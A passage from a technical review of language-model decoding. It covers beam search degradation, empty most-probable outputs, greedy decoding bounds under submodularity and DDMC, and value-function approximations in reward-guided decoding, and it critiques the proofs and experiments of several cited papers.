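All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current models. More training on complete responses should make the most probable sequence empty less often, as it did for Alpaca and Guanaco, but longer and more open-ended responses should make it empty more often.

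### What wider beams do

A wider beam finds more probable sequences on average, which moves the output towards the exact optimum. Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, measured the effect of widening the beam on three tasks. The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, for summarisation and BLEU for the other tasks.

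| Task | Width 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 25.27 | 26.00 | 26.11 | 25.11 | 23.09 | 21.38 |
| English–French translation | 40.15 | 40.77 | 40.83 | 40.52 | 38.64 | 35.03 |
| Summarisation | 33.56 | 34.22 | 34.16 | 34.01 | 33.67 | 33.23 |
| Image captioning | 29.66 | 32.36 | 31.96 | 30.04 | 29.87 | 29.79 |

Scores on every task peak at a beam width of 3 or 5. At width 250, scores on both translation tasks and summarisation are worse than with greedy decoding, while captioning scores are still slightly better.

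To find out why, Cohen and Beck looked at the steps where beam search had chosen a token other than the most probable one. For each of these steps, they measured the difference in log-probability between the two tokens. In one of their examples, the prefix "comment" can be followed by "vas", "est" or "venu", with log-probabilities of −0.69, −0.92 and −2.99. The difference is 0.23 for choosing "est" and 2.30 for choosing "venu".

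With a beam of width 5, 386 English–German translations began with a different token than greedy decoding chose. Of these, 200 scored better than the greedy translation and 169 scored worse. Wider beams produced more of these early departures, and most of the additional ones made the translation worse. The harmful departures also had larger gaps in probability between the chosen token and greedy decoding's choice. A typical bad translation started with a very improbable token and continued with highly predictable ones.

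An empty translation is an extreme case of this pattern, because the decoder accepts one improbable token and then has nothing left to predict. Copying the source sentence is similar, since the rest is easy to predict once the copying has begun. Cohen and Beck tried limiting the size of the gap and, separately, the rank of the chosen token. Each limit removed the drop in quality at large beam widths.

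Beam widths from different papers are only roughly comparable. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022) points out that two widely used libraries stop searching once they have collected k finished candidates, where k is the beam width, and discard any unfinished ones. Stahlberg and Byrne's beam search stops when the most probable candidate in the beam is complete. The two rules can return different sequences at the same width.

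### Why the most probable sequence is often bad

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the most probable translation has too little probability to represent what the model has learned. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models translating between English and German. On news text, the distinct translations sampled for a sentence together held only 7% to 9% of the total probability on average. The beam search result appeared among the samples for fewer than half the sentences. Across all their language pairs, the empty translation appeared for 3% to 33% of test sentences, and for those sentences it made up only about one in 1,000 samples.

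Eikema and Aziz's samples also matched the lengths and word patterns of human translations better than beam search outputs did. The model's distribution as a whole can therefore be sensible even when its most probable output is not. They suggest choosing the sample most similar, on average, to the other samples. With 30 samples per sentence, this beat beam search on average for Nepali and Sinhala, two languages with little training data, but not for German.

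However, low probability doesn't explain why the most probable output is bad. If a million good translations shared all the probability equally, each would have a one-in-a-million chance, yet any of them would be a good choice. For the most probable output to be bad, the model has to give a bad output more probability than any good one. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts that a model should not be judged by its most probable output, but looks for the cause of the bad ones.

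#### Noise in the training data

Yoshida and colleagues show that a small amount of noise can do this even in a perfectly trained model. Suppose an input has N equally good outputs. In a fraction ε of the training examples, one of ten bad outputs, chosen at random, replaces the good one. A model that learns these frequencies exactly gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad output ε/10. A bad output is then the most probable when

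$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10}>\frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varepsilon>\frac{10}{N+10}$$

| Good outputs, N | Noise needed to make a bad output the most probable |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1/3 |
| 1,000 | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.001% |
| 2^100 | 7.9 × 10^-30 |

Yoshida and colleagues assume that a very simple sentence has 20 translations and that a scientific paper has 2^100 possible abstracts. A third of the translation data would have to be bad before a bad output became the most probable one. For the abstracts, one bad example in a trillion is more than enough, although sampling from the model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

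The same calculation shows why the most probable translation is more often empty for long sentences. Suppose the empty translation always has a probability of 1/1000, and translating a sentence involves a series of independent choices between two equally good wordings. After nine choices, each good translation has a probability of about 1/513, still higher than the empty one. After ten, each has a probability of about 1/1025, so the empty translation becomes the most probable. In the Chinese–English model, the probability of an empty translation fell as sentences got longer, but much too slowly to offset the growing number of good translations.

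Varied noise has the opposite effect. In another example from Yoshida and colleagues, each word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelt. Sampled stories have ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The most probable story has no errors, because the correct spelling is the most probable choice for every word. The paper gives the chance of an error-free sample as 10^-100, which is the chance that every word is misspelt, but this mistake does not affect its argument.

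If a few repeated bad outputs hide the good ones, excluding them should reveal good text. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of each exact length up to 12 tokens. Once the length allowed a complete sentence, these translations were nearly always fluent and relevant. This fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that exact search did no harm at the length beam search had chosen, but Yoshida and colleagues tested only short texts.

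There is also direct evidence that noise in the training data can matter. According to Eikema and Aziz, *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that models trained on data containing copies of source sentences give such copies too much probability, and that wider beams return them more often. None of this establishes that noise made the empty translation the most probable output in the models Stahlberg and Byrne tested. Comparing the probability of an empty translation with the share of empty or cut-off translations in the training data would test this more directly.

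#### Errors in the model

A model can also give bad outputs more probability than its training data justify. The Zarma results seem to be an example, since 56 examples are too few to learn how words inflect. The hidden Markov model gave the inflections it generated an average log-probability of −8.58, only slightly above the −8.77 of the empty string. Forster and colleagues suggest that translation may have the same shortage of data on a larger scale, because it has far more possible outputs. They could not tell whether ambiguity or a lack of data was the main cause.

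In an ordinary translation model, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so ten equally good tokens can have at most 0.1 each. A long translation loses probability at every such choice, while an empty translation has no such choices. In *Jam or Cream First?*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2022) trained translation models with their method SCONES, which gives each token its own probability of being a valid continuation, so ten good tokens can all have probabilities close to 1.

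Training raises the score of the token in the reference translation and lowers the scores of all other tokens. A weight α controls how strongly it lowers them. With α = 0.2, exact search returned far better translations than with ordinary models.

| Direction | Ordinary, beam 4 | Ordinary, exact | SCONES, beam 4 | SCONES, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 39.6 | 23.7 | 39.3 | 39.1 |
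| English–German | 39.4 | 15.6 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| Finnish–English | 27.7 | 16.7 | 27.7 | 26.7 |
| English–Finnish | 19.0 | 10.1 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Lithuanian–English | 26.9 | 14.2 | 27.9 | 25.6 |
| English–Lithuanian | 12.0 | 7.1 | 12.7 | 12.1 |

The figures are BLEU scores. The exact search stopped after a million evaluations, a limit reached by at most 5.3% of sentences in any direction. Stahlberg and Kumar also built artificial languages with a controlled number of translations per sentence. As ambiguity increased, the ordinary model's optimum got much worse relative to its beam search output, while the SCONES optimum with α = 0.2 worsened much less. In the most ambiguous language, though, about a quarter of the SCONES searches did not finish.

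These results support the view that empty optima arise largely because good outputs have to share probability. They don't show that ordinary models estimate their probabilities badly, since even correct probabilities have to add up to 1. SCONES replaces the scoring function rather than repairing it, because its scores are not translation probabilities. Beam search was still slightly better than exact search in all six directions.

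#### A helpful bias in beam search

In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) argue that beam search, though poor at finding the most probable sequence, is good at producing text in which no token is very surprising. They connect this with a hypothesis from cognitive science that people prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence.

A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability. Meister and colleagues subtract a penalty from the log-probability of the whole sequence. At each step, the penalty is the squared difference between the surprisal of the chosen token and that of the most probable one, multiplied by a weight λ:

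$$\log p(y\mid x)-\lambda\sum_{t}\Big(u_t(y_t)-\min_{v}u_t(v)\Big)^2$$

Here u_t is the surprisal at step t. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary exact search. As λ grows without limit, the penalty rules out any departure from the most probable token, so the optimum is the greedy output. A similar penalty on sets of sequences gives beam search.

Suppose the end-of-sequence token has a probability of 1/1000 at the first step, while the most probable token has 1/2. The empty translation has a log-probability of −6.9, but its gap of 6.2 adds a penalty of 38.6 when λ = 1, which lowers its score to −45.5. A full translation with a log-probability of −20 that takes the most probable token at every step incurs no penalty, so it wins. The penalty lowers the scores of translations with the same large early departures that Cohen and Beck found in bad translations.

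The equivalence with greedy decoding is weak evidence on its own, because it only holds when the penalty far outweighs the probability. The experiments with moderate values of λ are more informative, because exact search on the penalised score came close to the quality of the best beam search. Translations with more even surprisal also had higher BLEU scores. With ordinary beam search, BLEU fell from 36.4 at width 5 to 14.7 at width 500, but it stayed above 35 with every modified score in the same comparison.

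So beam search's bias does help, but the experiments don't settle whether evenly spread surprisal is the reason. The penalty also rules out most empty translations, which would raise BLEU sharply by itself. Two of the penalties that measure evenness most directly, the variance of surprisal and the change in surprisal from one token to the next, performed worst of those tested. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because neither penalises high surprisal itself.

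## When is greedy decoding provably close to the best sequence?

Greedy decoding finds the most probable sequence if that sequence has a probability above 1/2. A sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' next-token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so each of them must also be above 1/2. That is more than any other token can have at the same step, so greedy decoding picks every token in the sequence.

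This guarantee fails below 1/2. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves this by constructing, for any smaller probability, a model in which greedy decoding misses the best sequence. In that model, a trap token, like A in the small tree from the first section, is more probable than the best sequence's first token.

Few long responses have close to half the probability, so a guarantee for them needs a different assumption. Researchers have proposed two, both covering the scores of unfinished sequences as well as complete ones. One is that tokens add less to the score as the sequence grows. The other is that appending the same token to two sequences brings their scores closer together. Each assumption excludes some scoring functions, so the guarantees don't conflict with the hardness proofs.

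### Scores with diminishing returns

Suppose a decoder wants the highest score f among strings of at most K tokens, and the empty string scores 0. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2013), in *String Submodular Functions with Curvature Constraints*, call f string submodular if it has two properties. The first is that adding text to the end of a string never lowers its score:

$$f(MN)\ \ge\ f(M)\quad\text{for all strings } M, N$$

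The second is diminishing returns. If M is a prefix of N, then any token a adds at least as much after M as it does after N:

$$f(Ma)-f(M)\ \ge\ f(Na)-f(N)$$

Let O be the best string and G_i the first i tokens that greedy decoding chooses. The bound on greedy decoding also requires that putting G_i in front of O does not lower O's score. This holds if adding text to the front of a string never lowers its score. The proof then compares greedy decoding with O at each step.

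1. After i − 1 steps, greedy decoding has the string G_{i−1}. Appending all of O to it would give a score of at least f(O), a gain of at least f(O) − f(G_{i−1}).
2. O has K tokens, so at least one of them contributes 1/K of this gain or more.
3. By diminishing returns, that token would add at least as much if it came directly after G_{i−1}.
4. Greedy decoding takes the token with the largest gain, so it closes at least 1/K of the remaining gap:

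$$f(O)-f(G_i)\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)\big(f(O)-f(G_{i-1})\big)$$

The gap starts at f(O) and shrinks by this factor K times, which gives

$$\frac{f(G_K)}{f(O)}\ \ge\ 1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^{K}\ >\ 1-\frac{1}{e}\approx 0.632$$

If the score is non-decreasing and has diminishing returns, greedy decoding is guaranteed at least 75% of the best score for two tokens, 65.1% for ten and 63.4% for a hundred. Alaei, Makhdoumi and Malekian (2010) proved the 1 − 1/e bound for such scores in *Maximizing Sequence-Submodular Functions and its Application to Online Advertising* and applied it to placing online advertisements. Their guarantee for a second problem, rewriting search queries, is about 47%.

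Greedy decoding can do as badly as the bound allows. Suppose a response consists of two sentences, each treated as a single token, and its reward is the number of required points it covers. Sentence P covers points 1 and 2, Q covers points 3 and 4, and R covers points 1 and 3. Each scores 2 on its own, so greedy decoding may start with R. Either of the other sentences then adds only one new point, for a total of 3. P followed by Q covers all four points, so starting with R gives greedy decoding 75% of the best score.

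### How curvature sharpens the bound

R causes trouble because its value overlaps with that of the other sentences. Zhang and colleagues measure such overlap with what they call total backward curvature:

$$\sigma=\max_{a,\,M}\left\{1-\frac{f(aM)-f(M)}{f(a)}\right\}$$

The curvature σ is the largest share of its value that a token can lose when it comes before other text. It is 0 when every token keeps its full value and 1 when some token loses all of it, as R does in front of P and Q. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2017) note in *Improved Bounds for the Greedy Strategy in Optimization Problems with Curvature* that, for set functions, zero curvature means the score is the sum of the items' separate values, so greedy selection is optimal.

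Curvature improves the first step of the proof. Appending O to G_{i−1} now gives at least f(O) + (1 − σ)f(G_{i−1}), because the greedy tokens keep part of their own value. If extra text at the front never lowers a score, the bound becomes

$$\frac{f(G_K)}{f(O)}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1-\Big(1-\frac{\sigma}{K}\Big)^{K}\right)\ >\ \frac{1-e^{-\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

For any length, this guarantees at least 63% of the best score at σ = 1, 79% at σ = 0.5 and 95% at σ = 0.1. A simpler version applies when tokens are added at the end of a string. If every token keeps at least 90% of its value wherever a decoder appends it, greedy decoding gets at least 90% of the best score.

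Zhang and colleagues also allow tokens to reinforce each other slightly. They define η as the largest factor by which one token can increase the gain from the next, so diminishing returns means η ≤ 1. With η = 1.1, the guarantee for greedy decoding is still 48% for ten tokens, but it falls to about 0.07% for a hundred because the possible reinforcement compounds at every step.

These curvatures are hard to compute because each is a maximum over all strings, including strings longer than K. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2015), in *Bounding the Greedy Strategy in Finite-Horizon String Optimization*, replaced the original conditions with ones that only involve strings of at most K tokens. They require diminishing returns up to that length, and they test what happens when the first i greedy tokens replace the first i tokens of the best string. The resulting mixture must score at least

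$$\frac{i}{K}f(G_i)+\Big(1-\frac{i}{K}\Big)f(O)$$

This gives the same bound of 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K. Checking the condition directly would require knowing O, but a problem's structure can sometimes guarantee that it holds. In one example, a planner assigns agents to a task one after another, and the score is the probability that at least one agent succeeds. The conditions hold if every agent has at least a 50% chance of success at every stage.

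A more recent bound uses quantities that a decoder can compute as it goes. Li, Van Over and colleagues (2024), in *On Bounds for Greedy Schemes in String Optimization based on Greedy Curvatures*, do not assume submodularity. They assume that each token of the best string adds no more in its place than it would score alone, and that a decoder could also have chosen it at the same step of the greedy string. The best score is then at most the sum of K single-token scores. If any token can follow any other, none of these exceeds the score of the first greedy token g₁, so

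$$\frac{f(G_K)}{f(O)}\ \ge\ \frac{f(G_K)}{K\,f(g_1)}$$

Li and colleagues also extend an older bound based on greedy curvature, α, the largest ratio between a token's score alone and its gain at a later step of greedy decoding. If all those gains are positive, greedy decoding is guaranteed at least 1/K + (K − 1)/(Kα) of the best score. This guarantee is never higher than the one from single-token scores. In their example with three stages and five agents, greedy selection was optimal. The single-token bound guaranteed 78.2% of the best score, compared with 58.9% from greedy curvature and 63.2% from 1 − 1/e.

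Both bounds are likely to be weak for long text. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, the first token alone scores 0.1, and the response has 200 tokens. The single-token bound cannot exceed 1/(200 × 0.1), or 5%, even if greedy decoding reaches the top score. In Li and colleagues' sensor-placement experiment, both bounds also fell as the number of sensors grew.

### Which scores for text have diminishing returns?

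Sequence probability and log-probability don't even satisfy the monotone condition, since adding tokens can only lower them. Surprisal, the negative log-probability, rises with every token, but maximising it means searching for the least probable sequence.

Most reward functions have a different problem because they score only complete responses. If every unfinished sequence is given a score of 0, the end-of-sequence token adds the entire reward. Diminishing returns would require this token to add at least as much to the empty string as to any other text, so no response could score higher than the empty one.

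A reward that gives credit along the way is more likely to satisfy the conditions. The number of distinct points a response covers satisfies all of them, because repeating a point adds nothing and no later sentence removes a point already covered. The probability that at least one of several independent attempts succeeds also satisfies them, if each attempt is a single choice and its probability of success doesn't depend on the order of the attempts.

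Rewards for correctness don't meet the conditions for these guarantees. A false sentence at the end can spoil a good answer, and so can "The following is false:" at the beginning. Returns can also increase, because the last step of a proof may be worthless alone but complete the argument after the other steps. There is no reason to expect a reward model trained on people's judgements of whole responses to avoid these cases.

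### Scores that shared tokens bring together

Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, propose an assumption that does not require scores to rise. They call it "diminishing distance with more commons", or DDMC. If y and z are sequences of the same length, adding the same token τ to both must not widen the difference between their scores u:

$$|u(y\tau)-u(z\tau)|\ \le\ |u(y)-u(z)|$$

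The guarantee also requires the single-level deviation, ε, to be small. Where another sequence first departs from the best one, the scores of the two prefixes must differ by at most ε. Adding more end-of-sequence tokens to a finished response must also leave its score unchanged, and adding any other token must not raise it.

Let o be the best sequence and g the greedy one. Shin and colleagues track the gap between their first l tokens:

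$$R_l=u(o_{1:l})-u(g_{1:l})$$

1. They pad both sequences with end-of-sequence tokens to the maximum length L, so the prefixes always have equal lengths.
2. They form a hybrid from the first l − 1 greedy tokens and the best sequence's l-th token.
3. The hybrid and the best sequence's prefix end in the same token. By DDMC, their scores differ by at most |R_{l−1}|.
4. Greedy decoding could have chosen the hybrid's last token, so its own prefix scores at least as high as the hybrid.

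It follows that R_l ≤ |R_{l−1}|. The gap is at most ε where the two sequences first differ, and Shin and colleagues conclude that it is still at most ε at the end.

#### When greedy decoding gets ahead

The conclusion does not follow if greedy decoding is ahead of the best sequence at some step before the end. If its prefix is ahead by 1, then R_{l−1} = −1, and the inequality allows it to be behind by 1 at the next step. The proof refers to an earlier one that starts by assuming the gaps are never negative, and neither proof covers negative gaps. These are common, because greedy decoding picks the best-scoring token and is therefore level or ahead where the two sequences first differ.

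In a small example, every response has three tokens, each either A or B, and the third doesn't affect the score.

| First two tokens | Score after one token | Score after two | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| A B | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| B A | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| B B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In this table, adding the same token to two sequences never widens the gap between their scores, so DDMC holds. Greedy decoding starts with A, then B, and ends with a score of 0. The best response starts with B, then A, and scores 0.99. Their scores differ by only 0.01 at the first token but by 0.99 at the end. The example leaves out early stopping, so it tests the chain of inequalities but not every assumption in the theorem.

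A stricter version of the small-deviation condition, applied to every possible departure from the best sequence, rules out this example because switching from B A to B B changes the score by 1. But this version also makes the choice of decoder almost irrelevant, since choosing tokens at random would have nearly the same guarantee as greedy decoding. Swapping one token of the best sequence changes the score of its prefix by at most ε, and by DDMC the difference carried over from earlier tokens cannot grow. Each step therefore adds at most ε to the gap between the best sequence and any other, so every response scores within Lε of the best.

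#### A difference, not a ratio

Shin and colleagues state their theorem as a ratio, with greedy decoding reaching at least 1 − ε of the best score. The proof in their appendix bounds the difference instead:

$$u(o)-u(g)\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

A bound on the difference between the two scores implies the bound on their ratio only if the best score is at least 1, and sequence probabilities are almost always far smaller. Suppose greedy decoding diverges from the best sequence after a shared prefix of probability 0.01, where the two next tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. The deviation ε is then 0.001. If the best complete response has a probability of one in a billion, even a response with probability zero is within ε of it, so the bound would be uninformative here even if every step of the proof held.

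### Do language models satisfy DDMC?

In the small tree, A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, a gap of 0.2. After the shared token c1, the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.40, so the gap grows to 0.34. DDMC fails where greedy decoding goes wrong.

The condition is strictest when two prefixes are equally probable. The gap is then zero and must stay zero, so every next token must have the same probability after both. For example, if "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" were equally probable and equally long, "Paris" would have to be equally probable after both.

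DDMC rules out any use of context if the scores are log-probabilities, which would otherwise address the problem of tiny scores because a difference of ε in log-probability corresponds to a probability ratio of e^−ε. If y is more probable than z, appending the same token to both must not widen the gap, so the token can be no more probable after y than after z. This holds for every token, and each set of next-token probabilities sums to 1, so the two sets must be identical. They must also be identical if y and z are equally probable. Next-token probabilities could therefore depend only on the position in the sequence. Greedy decoding would find the most probable sequence of any given length for such a model, but the model could not produce sensible text.

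The same problem arises with rewards. If all unfinished sequences score 0, the gap between any two of them is zero and must stay zero when the end-of-sequence token is added, so all complete responses of the same length would have the same reward. Shin and colleagues avoid this in part of their work by scoring each unfinished response as if it ended there. Even then, the two unfinished sentences about France and Japan could both score 0, while adding "Paris" makes one true and the other false.

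Shin and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why greedy decoding works so well in practice. They write that greedy decoding finds the most probable sequence exactly if DDMC holds for the model's probabilities. But in Stahlberg and Byrne's translation experiment, greedy decoding missed the most probable sequence for most sentences, so finding it cannot explain why the translations were good.

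### Looking several tokens ahead

A decoder can sometimes recover from a misleading next token by choosing k tokens at a time. It scores every possible block of k tokens, picks the one with the highest score and repeats. Shin and colleagues relax DDMC to match this method. Under their condition, adding the same k tokens to two sequences must not widen the gap between them, though the gap may widen in between. DDMC implies this weaker condition, because a gap that never widens at any single step cannot be wider after k steps.

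The proof compares the best sequence with the decoder's sequence once per block. Each time, it replaces the decoder's latest block with the corresponding block from the best sequence and uses the same two comparisons as before. Shin and colleagues only outline this argument, and the outline has the same weakness when the decoder gets ahead of the best sequence midway.

In the small tree, looking two tokens ahead finds B c1, but this is exhaustive search, since the tree is only two tokens deep. For longer responses, a vocabulary of n tokens gives n^k possible blocks of k tokens at each step. With 32,000 tokens, choosing each two-token block takes about a billion evaluations. Keeping only the 15 most probable tokens at each position makes four-token blocks feasible, at about 50,000 evaluations each, but may exclude the best sequence.

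### Learning an unknown score

Shin and colleagues' main results are for a decoder that is not given the scoring function. It answers T queries in turn, commits to each token as it goes and receives only a noisy score for each finished response. Its regret is the expected score of the best response minus that of its own response, summed over all T queries. If the average regret per query falls towards zero, the decoder is learning to match the best response.

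Without DDMC, learning can be hopeless. In one lower bound, there are two tokens and 2^L sequences of length L. For each query, a randomly chosen sequence scores 1, a close neighbour scores almost 1, and everything else scores 0. Earlier queries don't help to find the next hiding place, so the regret is at least

$$T\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{L-2}}\right)$$

At a length of 12, the decoder loses at least 99.9% of the available score. Repeating the same query doesn't remove the problem if the scores of different responses are unrelated, because the decoder has to learn about each response separately. Its regret is then at least of order min(√(n^L T), T).

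Shin and colleagues give two greedy algorithms that avoid this exponential growth when DDMC holds. For changing queries, they assume that the score is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. The algorithm, EOFUL, keeps a range of weights that fit the scores observed so far. At each position it chooses the token with the highest score under any weights in that range, and after each response it narrows the range. Its regret is of order

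$$c\,L\sqrt{dT\log T}$$

The constant c limits how much more uncertain a prefix's score can be than the finished response's score. This limit is necessary because the decoder must choose between prefixes but receives scores only for finished responses.

For a single repeated query, the score needs no such formula. The second algorithm, GreedyETC, tries every possible next token many times, each time ending the response immediately afterwards. It keeps the token with the best average score and moves to the next position. The theorem gives a regret of order

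$$n\,L\,T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$$

Shin and colleagues' abstract gives a slower growth rate, √(T^{2/3}), but the theorem and its proof support only the rate above. When scores lie between 0 and 1, even a decoder that always scores 0 has a regret of at most T. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a length of 20, the theorem's bound falls below T only after about 10^19 rounds, ignoring constant factors. Both regret proofs also chain the gaps from one token to the next without fully handling cases where the greedy sequence gets ahead.

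### What the experiments measured

Shin and colleagues looked for signs of DDMC in question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA and from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless responses. They represented each sequence by the average of the internal vectors that the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct computes for the sequence's tokens. They then grouped pairs of sequences by the number of tokens they shared at the end, and computed the average distance between paired sequences in each group. This distance tended to fall as the number of shared tokens rose. The same was true on two more datasets and with other measures of distance.

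One of the distances in the test came from a linear score with all weights set to 1, and the others were general distances between vectors. The test did not use the model's sequence probabilities or a trained reward. The results are also averages over different pairs, as Shin and colleagues acknowledge, while DDMC has to hold for every pair and every added token. The average can fall even if many individual gaps widen, and a single widening gap can be enough to make greedy decoding miss the best sequence.

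Averaging the vectors may account for part of the trend. If two ten-token sequences each gain the same extra vector, the distance between their averages shrinks by one eleventh, whatever the token means. In practice, the vectors for a shared token differ because they depend on the preceding text, but they are probably similar.

The learning experiment tests greedy decoding more directly. Shin and colleagues used an artificial score that combined Llama's output with a weighted sum of features, and they compared EOFUL with greedy decoding that used the correct score. In the sample responses they print from the last two of 10,000 rounds, EOFUL scored −1.57 and 28.34, while greedy decoding scored −2.99 and 22.87. Greedy decoding missed a better response both times despite using the correct score, and in the second sample it fell at least 5.47 short of the best response. Shin and colleagues report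 that EOFUL often beat greedy decoding in this way, and they accept that greedy decoding is not always optimal.

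## What do errors in a value function cost reward-guided decoding?

The guarantees for greedy decoding require a score for every unfinished response, but most reward models are trained only on complete ones. A value function provides these scores by estimating the reward each response will receive once complete. With the right value function, a decoder can sample exactly from the tilted distribution, one token at a time.

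The exact value function usually takes too much computation to calculate, so practical methods approximate it. With some approximations, the decoder misses the best response even when it computes them perfectly. Small errors can also compound over a long response, although a decoder that sometimes deletes tokens can correct for them.

### The exact next-token rule

The tilted distribution gives a complete response y the probability p(y)e^{βr(y)}/Z_β. Adding this up over every response that starts with the prefix y_{1:t} gives p(y_{1:t})V_β(y_{1:t})/Z_β, where

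$$V_\beta(y_{1:t})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[e^{\beta r(y)}\mid y_{1:t}\big]$$

is the average exponentiated reward when the reference model completes the prefix. Dividing the total for a prefix by the total for the prefix one token shorter gives the next-token probability:

$$\pi_\beta(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})=p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})\,\frac{V_\beta(y_{1:t})}{V_\beta(y_{1:t-1})}$$

Because the denominator is the same for every candidate token, the decoder multiplies each token's reference probability by V_β and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares this with sampling complete responses and rejecting most of them. Rejection can take about 2^T attempts for a response of T tokens, even if the tilt never more than doubles any single token's probability.

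For an empty prefix, V_β is the normalising constant Z_β, which is #P-hard to compute for some models, so an exact value function is not available in general.

The soft value, defined as (1/β) log V_β, is on the same scale as the reward. It is close to the mean reward of the completions when β is small and close to the best reward when β is large. In the small tree from the first section, B always leads to a reward of 0.6, while A leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The next table shows how the probability of choosing A depends on the value the decoder uses.

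| Value used | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value (exact) | 0.16 at β = 1, 0.77 at β = 10 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Mean reward | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Best reward | 1 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

The mean reward is a good substitute for the soft value at β = 1, but at β = 10, decoding with it almost never takes the branch that contains the best response, and the expected reward is 0.60 instead of 0.96.

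Estimating V_β from samples is also harder when β is large, because rare completions with high rewards dominate the average. At β = 10, the true V_β after A is about 2,200, but if ten sampled completions all miss A c1, which happens 35% of the time, the estimate is 1.

### What decoders use instead

#### A reward model on unfinished text

The simplest substitute for a value function is the reward model itself. ARGS (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses a reward model's score for the text so far to adjust the next-token probabilities at each step.

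However, the usual training of a reward model doesn't determine these scores. As *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes, people compare pairs of complete responses, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. In the small tree, a reward model that scores every complete response correctly could give prefix A a score of 5 and prefix B a score of 0, or the reverse, and the training loss would be the same. A real reward model probably scores prefixes more sensibly, but the loss doesn't make those scores match the rewards of the completions.

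Checking unfinished text makes more sense when the reward is a rule that a prefix can already break, such as valid syntax. Locally constrained decoding excludes any token that breaks the rule and otherwise keeps the model's probabilities. It doesn't account for how likely each remaining token is to lead to a violation later, so it doesn't sample from the model's distribution over valid responses.

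#### The mean reward of completions

The value function in controlled decoding (Mudgal et al.) is the mean reward of the reference model's completions of a prefix. A network can learn it from many sampled completions by predicting their rewards from the prefixes.

In the small tree, greedy decoding on mean values chooses B, because its mean reward is 0.6 and the alternative's is 0.1. It gets a reward of 0.6 instead of 1. Rohatgi and colleagues give a similar example for longer responses. The reference model produces T random bits, where T is even. If the first bit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last T/2 bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. If the first bit is 1, the reward is always 2^(1−T/2). The mean reward is twice as high after 1 as after 0, so greedy decoding chooses 1. With 20 bits, it gets a reward of about 0.002 instead of 1.

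Beam search fails in the same way unless the beam is very wide. After ten bits, 512 prefixes start with 1, and all of them have a higher mean value than any prefix that starts with 0. A beam of width 512 or less therefore drops every prefix that could lead to a reward of 1.

Sampling does better than greedy decoding with the same values. Rohatgi and colleagues show that sampling responses in proportion to p(y)r(y) has an expected reward of at least 1/3 in this example. The exact value function for this distribution is the mean reward. In the small tree, sampling chooses A with probability 0.2 and has an expected reward of 0.68, compared with 0.6 for greedy decoding.

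If every reward is either 0 or 1, the mean also contains all the information needed for the exact rule. With a success probability m after some prefix,

$$V_\beta=1+(e^{\beta}-1)\,m$$

A decoder can therefore learn m and convert it to the correct weight. Using e^{βm} as the weight instead underweights prefixes with a small chance of success. For m = 0.1 and β = 10, the weight would be 2.7 instead of about 2,200.

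Mean values can still work well when the reference model's completions vary little. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) tested controlled decoding on a task where a model must find the right path from the centre of a star-shaped graph. The unguided GPT-2 models effectively chose the first node at random and then followed that path, so they were right 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the number of paths. Controlled decoding raised accuracy to 98.6–99.9%. The first node practically determines the outcome, so the mean, soft and best values are almost the same.

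#### A value borrowed from an aligned model

Transfer Q*, from Chakraborty and colleagues, estimates values from the completions of a model already fine-tuned for the reward. This model is more likely to produce good completions, so its mean reward is closer to the best reward. If fine-tuning has tilted the small tree with β = 10, the aligned model almost always follows A with c1. The borrowed value of A is then almost 1, and greedy decoding finds the best response. With β = 2, the borrowed value is only 0.45, and greedy decoding still takes B. Greedy decoding switches from B to A at about β = 2.6.

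In their experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues considered ten candidate tokens at each step and generated one completion for each. A 200-token response then requires generating about 200,000 tokens, if every completion also ends at token 200. The reward of a single completion is also a noisy estimate of the mean reward.

The Transfer Q* paper used GPT-4 to compare responses to 300 prompts in each of three setups. Transfer Q* won or tied 65% to 67% of comparisons with controlled decoding, and 68% to 74% of comparisons with ARGS applied to the aligned model. Those figures include ties, so they don't show how often Transfer Q* was better. The original code for controlled decoding was unavailable, so the paper used an approximation without the trained value network.

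### What the bounds guarantee

#### Transfer Q*

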